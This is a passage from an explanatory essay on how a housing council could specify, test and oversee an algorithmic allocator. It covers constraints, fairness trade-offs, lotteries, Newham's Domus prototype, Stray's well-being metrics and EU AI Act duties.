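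A ban on discrimination is harder to program. Deleting ethnicity from the data stops the allocator from using it directly, but a rule that rewards ten years of local residence may still shut out recent immigrants. The council can detect this only by comparing results between groups.

Constraints also limit the damage from bad predictions. In the earlier example of a survey that left out stairs, the allocator sent D to the upper-floor flat, for a true total of 20. If a constraint had barred D from homes without step-free access, the allocator would have housed A and B using the same faulty predictions, for a true total of 24.

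### What a constraint costs, and who should decide

Reserving H1 for D lowers total satisfaction by 2 points. An official could describe this as a loss of 8 per cent of total satisfaction or of 25 per cent of the gain from letting the two homes, which falls from 8 points to 6. Both figures are correct, so the council should publish the loss in points and say which household goes without.

The loss from the reservation also depends on the objective. If the council uses the earlier formula with an inequality aversion of 2, the best allocation already gives H1 to D, so the reservation causes no loss.

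The council could instead give D's points extra weight, but doubling them would only bring D level with A, and an applicant who would gain 5 points from H1 would still beat D. A constraint that reserves the flat holds whoever else applies, but it also holds even if H1 would do almost nothing for D. A sensible reservation therefore includes a way to end it, such as opening the flat to everyone if nobody who needs it accepts within four weeks.

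Constraints can also conflict. If the council also refuses to leave anyone in a shelter, H2 has to go to A and the total falls to 21. If it then forbids leaving a family overcrowded, three households must be given homes but there are only two, so no allocation satisfies every rule. Someone has to decide beforehand which rule to relax.

Elected councillors seem the right people to decide whether D's reservation justifies the loss to A, after hearing from disabled and homeless residents and before anyone knows which applicants the rule will affect. Engineers can calculate that loss, but they have no authority to decide that A should bear it. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* warns that metrics can create an illusion of objectivity and so take political decisions away from democratic processes. The danger is at least as great in housing, when a council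 can present a choice between A and D as the output of a formula.

The table leaves out a good argument for the reservation. Suppose an ordinary flat that would suit A as well as H1 does comes up every month, but an accessible one comes up only once a year. Making A wait a month reduces satisfaction by 4 points for a twelfth of a year, or about 0.3 points over the year. Making D wait a year reduces it by 2 points. The reservation then raises total satisfaction over the year, although it seems to lower it on the day of the letting.

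### Why institutions use several principles

Most institutions that share out scarce goods don't maximise any single quantity. The political theorist Jon Elster studied how they choose, and called the subject local justice. Das draws on this work to argue that their priorities often don't fit a rule that maximises a sum or a product, or one that favours the worst off. Besides need, outcome and benefit, these institutions use waiting time, lotteries, age, quotas for particular groups, and sometimes influence, as when universities favour the children of former students.

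Los Angeles combines several of these when it allocates supportive housing. According to *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services*, the vulnerability score once set the order of the queue and now helps to determine who is eligible. A building's funding source may restrict some homes to veterans or people with HIV. Staff have also considered what caseworkers tell them about the client.

One reason to mix principles is that each can limit the faults of another. A pure waiting list makes someone in danger wait behind someone comfortable, and a pure needs test can leave a household with moderate needs waiting forever. Giving some weight to time on the list improves that household's chance of being housed.

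A principle isn't justified just because institutions use it. Das describes a Seattle committee that decided who would get dialysis in the 1960s and relied heavily on social worth, which mostly meant economic status. He also notes that a series of decisions, each just in its own setting, may together disadvantage one group. A single man without children might rank behind families for housing, behind sicker people for treatment and behind younger people for training, and no institution would notice that he always loses.

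### Lotteries between equal claims

Some households will have claims that the council cannot tell apart. The philosopher John Broome argues that fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. When two people have equal claims to one flat, the council cannot divide the flat between them, but it can give each an equal chance of getting it.

A random draw also has practical advantages, because applicants gain nothing by exaggerating and officials cannot favour anyone. The alternative is often to rank people by differences smaller than the measurement error. The result then also depends on luck, although it looks like a judgement.

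It is hard to decide which claims are equal. C's claim to H1 is plainly weaker than A's, so a draw between them would be unfair to A. A's and D's claims are closer. If the council can't rule out that D's points are worth twice as much as A's, it could give H2 to B and draw lots between A and D for H1. Taking the points at face value, the expected total is then 23, halfway between the totals for the two possible results.

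Repeated draws can leave unlucky households waiting a long time. If ten households with equal claims draw lots for one flat a month, and a new household replaces each winner, each household has a 28 per cent chance of losing its first twelve draws. Giving households an extra ticket for each past loss would reduce this risk while keeping the draw.

### Writing the objective down

The council should publish its answers to the seven questions from the first section before anyone writes a program. This is one possible set of answers.

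| Question | An answer precise enough to program |
|---|---|
| What kind of satisfaction? | Satisfaction with the home, from 0 to 10 |
| Whose? | Every household on the list on 1 January, counted once each, with one adult of its choice answering for it |
| Measured how, and when? | By an outside firm, by telephone, one year after the lettings, with answers hidden from housing officers |
| Compared how? | A point counts the same for every household, with a yearly check for groups that use the scale differently |
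| With what predicted gain? | The average for similar households that moved, minus the average for similar households that did not |
| Combined by what formula? | Inequality aversion of 1, with scores below 1 counted as 1, and a draw between tied allocations |
| Within what limits? | Accessible homes go first to those who need them, and nobody gets a home they cannot enter or afford |

If two programmers implement the document separately, their programs should house the same people, except where lots are drawn. If they don't, the document has left something unspecified. Suppose the scores in the four-household example stand for satisfaction with the home. D then gets H1 under the last rule, and inequality aversion of 1 ranks allocations by the product of the scores. The product is 672 whether H2 goes to A or to B, so the council draws lots. Without the rule about ties, the result might depend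 on the order in which a programmer listed the households.

### A trial beside human decisions

The next check is to run the allocator on real vacancies while staff go on deciding as before. Nobody acts on its recommendations, so its mistakes hurt no one. Where its recommendation differs from the staff's choice, someone outside both the staff and the team running the allocator should examine the case without knowing which choice was the allocator's.

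Officers in Newham normally work through spreadsheets to find the 20 households that best match each temporary home. Jessel reports that they consider the number of bedrooms, nearby medical facilities, children's special educational needs, and how much a household could add to its housing benefit to cover the rent. Newham's prototype, Domus, produces the list of 20 automatically and gives each household a percentage match. The percentage describes how well the home fits the household, so it doesn't show which household would gain most from it.

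The council's head of AI, Nathan Nagaiah, told Jessel that the prototype had been 89.2 per cent accurate in trials, compared with less than 60 per cent for officers using spreadsheets. His team wanted to reach 95 per cent before live trials, which he hoped would start in July 2026. These figures mean little without a definition of a correct match. If the standard was a checklist of criteria, a program that applies the checklist would naturally score higher than a tired officer, even if the checklist left out something important.

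There is no public report that the live test took place. The council would have to approve any wider use after the test. Newham Council states on its website that trained officers make or review every decision that affects people's access to services, but the page does not mention Domus. Officers who check the 20 names on a list may find nothing wrong with any of them and still miss a more suitable household in 21st place, so reviewers should also check a random sample of the households that the program left out.

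Human decisions need the same scrutiny. Inside Housing's *London council to prosecute housing officer over temporary accommodation fraud* reports that a whistleblower led Newham to a staff member who, according to the council, had assigned 35 temporary homes to ineligible people. A trial that counted those allegedly fraudulent lettings as correct would have penalised a program for deciding differently.

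Other councils are testing AI on paperwork, where mistakes are easier to reverse. According to MHCLG Digital's *Cutting admin, not corners* (2026), a government team spent three months working with nine councils on a tool that drafts housing plans, answers questions about a case and finds similar cases. The team assessed accuracy, bias and accessibility, but its account gives no figures for any of them.

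### What people in homeless services think

*Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* reports interviews with 13 policymakers in Los Angeles, some of whom had been homeless. They welcomed the idea of an AI matching tool if its designers were thoughtful and people still took part in the decisions, but didn't agree on a design. The interviewers showed them how an existing research model would have allocated housing and its predicted gains in fairness, but said little about the assumptions behind the predictions. This may have made the tool seem more dependable than it was.

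Frontline workers, unlike policymakers, also have to explain a score to the person in front of them. Tzu-Sheng Kuo and colleagues (2023) used comic strips to ask county workers, service providers and homeless people about a housing tool already in use. Participants criticised its objective, its data and how staff used it. Most had no technical training, so a council has little excuse for consulting only experts. It should ask workers and applicants during the trial, while their answers can still change the design.

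### Following up people who did and did not get a home

A year after the lettings, the council should survey the households it housed and similar households it did not, since some people's satisfaction would have risen anyway. Households that lost a draw between equal claims are an ideal comparison group.

The council also has to follow households that leave the list, many of which will have found somewhere to live. If it surveys only households still waiting, the comparison group will look worse off than it should, and the allocator will look better.

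### Stray's process, and what happened at Facebook and YouTube

*Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being* (Stray, 2020) proposes a similar cycle for companies whose algorithms affect many people. The company first decides which community it wants to benefit, then chooses a measure of well-being with that community's members. Next, it finds a proxy for the measure that it can collect and predict. It uses the proxy to judge the team that runs the system and may write it into the algorithm. Afterwards, it evaluates the results and revises the measure.

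Judging the team by the measure matters because the best improvement may be a change outside the algorithm, such as installing a lift in D's current building. But this also gives the team a reason to make the figures look better than they are, so someone else should run the survey.

For the first step, Stray cites WeBuildAI, a project with a charity that delivers donated food. Donors, drivers and local charities each helped build a model of their own priorities, such as travel time or neighbourhood poverty. For each donation, the models rank the possible destinations and a voting rule combines their rankings.

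Stray describes two large companies that did only part of this. In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's product teams would aim for "meaningful social interactions" instead of relevant content. Facebook justified the change by citing research that linked active use of social media to well-being. It asked a panel of thousands of people what content they had found most meaningful, trained a model to predict such interactions, and ranked posts partly by the predictions. It told investors that related changes to its video recommendations had cut time on the site by about 5 per cent, or 50 million hours a day. It published no evidence on whether people were better off as a result.

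Facebook's own researchers later concluded, in internal memos reported by The Wall Street Journal (2021), that the new algorithm made angry voices louder because it gave so much weight to reshared posts. Some European political parties told Facebook that they had shifted their policies to do better on the platform. Surveys of individual users would be unlikely to reveal such an effect, because it falls on public life as a whole.

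In the early 2010s, YouTube decided to maximise watch time, on the theory that viewers who watch for longer are happier. In 2015, it began asking viewers whether they were satisfied with particular recommendations, and it later added signs of satisfaction, such as likes, to the algorithm's objectives. When it stopped recommending some lurid videos, watch time in the affected group was half a per cent lower after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and risen further. A company or council that judged such a change too early would reverse it.

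The figures on watch time come from YouTube's own head of engineering. Stray found no public evaluation of the effect on well-being at either company, and no sign that either had consulted users on which measure to adopt. He still argues, in Partnership on AI's *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics*, that ignoring the effects of large optimising systems would be no better. That is reasonable for systems already in use, but a council that has not yet built its allocator can insist on an evaluation first.

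### When fairness between groups conflicts

The council should break down its results by ethnicity, sex, disability and family type at each stage, from recommendation to outcome. Jo, Tang and colleagues (2022) explain in *Fairness in Contextual Resource Allocation Systems* why checking one stage isn't enough. A Los Angeles committee found that Black people received housing at the same rate as white people but returned to homelessness more often. Caseworkers there have also described Black clients who were recommended for housing but didn't get a home because no landlord would accept them.

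Equal allocation and equal outcomes usually conflict. Suppose a council has 100 flats to divide between two groups of 100 people each. In the first group, 80 per cent of people would escape homelessness with a flat and 40 per cent without one. In the second, the figures are 60 and 20 per cent. If each group gets 50 flats, 60 per cent of the first group and 40 per cent of the second escape homelessness. To bring both to 50 per cent, the council would have to give 25 flats to the first group and 75 to the second.

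Even two measures of how much people benefit can conflict. A group's average gain compares its members' results with the worst they could have had, which here means getting no home. Its average shortfall compares their results with the best available home. Mashiat, Gitiaux and colleagues (2022), in *Trade-offs Between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation*, prove that groups can be equal on both only if they could gain equally much on average. For each household,

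gain + shortfall = best possible score − worst possible score.

Suppose households in group P could gain up to 4 points each and households in group Q up to 2.

| Allocation | Gain, P | Gain, Q | Shortfall, P | Shortfall, Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal gains | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Equal shortfalls | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Between the two | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

In the last row, the council seems to favour P if it looks at gains, and Q if it looks at shortfalls. Mashiat and colleagues found a real case in the records of a regional homelessness system, where the existing allocation favoured households with children by one measure and households without children by the other.

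Measuring gains as ratios can give yet another answer, just as multiplying the scores made D's two-point gain count as much as B's four-point gain.

In housing, the shortfall measure makes a council with no really suitable homes for disabled people look blameless. If D gets H1, the best home available to D, the shortfall is zero, although D's score is still only 4. Gains seem a better main test of an allocator, but the council should publish final scores beside them, since low scores after a move can show that it needs different homes.

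These comparisons are impossible if the council has deleted the data on people's characteristics. Domus removes names, gender, ethnicity and sexual orientation before matching, to protect against bias. That is a reasonable precaution, but somebody has to keep the information separately to check the results. Jo and colleagues show that, in their framework, a policy that can use group membership as well as predicted risks and benefits can be as fair as the available information allows. But deliberately using ethnicity to choose tenants would be unlawful in many places, so a council may have to correct a disparity by changing other rules.

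### Appeals and a date for revision

The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman notes that applicants in England already have a statutory right to ask for a review of any decision about the facts of their case that is likely to affect whether they get a home. The right is useful only if applicants can see those facts. D can challenge a record that fails to mention a wheelchair, but a letter that gives only a match of 62 per cent would not show D the omission.

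A review of the facts may not cover every objection to an allocator's decision. An applicant may accept every fact in the file and still say that the prediction is wrong for them, like the wheelchair user with a brother downstairs. Someone with the power to change the result should hear such cases. If an appeal succeeds after the flat has been let, the council can't evict the new tenant, but it can offer the applicant the next suitable home.

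Appeals also reveal errors in the system, but unevenly, because people with advisers appeal more often. The council can also check a random sample of files. Das describes research on audits of this kind, which verify what applicants say about themselves and so give them a reason to be truthful.

Finally, the written objective should expire on a set date unless councillors renew it. Stray argues that no measure should stay fixed, because people learn to game it and the world changes. A hospital closure, for example, could make distance from medical care matter much more. Between revisions, the council should change the objective only in an emergency and should publish the reason. Otherwise, officials could adjust it whenever the results looked bad.

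### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 lists as high-risk AI systems those that public authorities, or others acting for them, use to assess people's eligibility for essential public benefits and services, or to grant or withdraw such support. The Act's preamble mentions housing assistance in this context. An allocator that predicts applicants' satisfaction from their personal data would therefore almost certainly be high-risk when a public authority uses it to let homes. This is less clear for a non-profit landlord that chooses tenants on its own behalf.

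Calling the tool advisory would probably not change this. The Act exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but never one that profiles people, for example by predicting their needs or preferences from personal data. But a simple list that sorts applicants by date, under rules that officials wrote, probably isn't an AI system under the Act.

Once the high-risk rules apply, suppliers have to manage risks, examine their data for bias, keep logs and make human oversight possible. They must also state in their technical documentation what the system is designed to optimise. A public body has to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before using it, appoint competent people to oversee it, monitor it, and tell applicants that it is helping to decide their case. Anyone significantly affected by the decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it.

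The Act does not bind Newham when it houses its own residents, because the United Kingdom has left the EU. Those residents rely instead on the right to a review, data protection law, and the Equality Act 2010, which requires public bodies to consider how their policies affect people with characteristics such as a disability.
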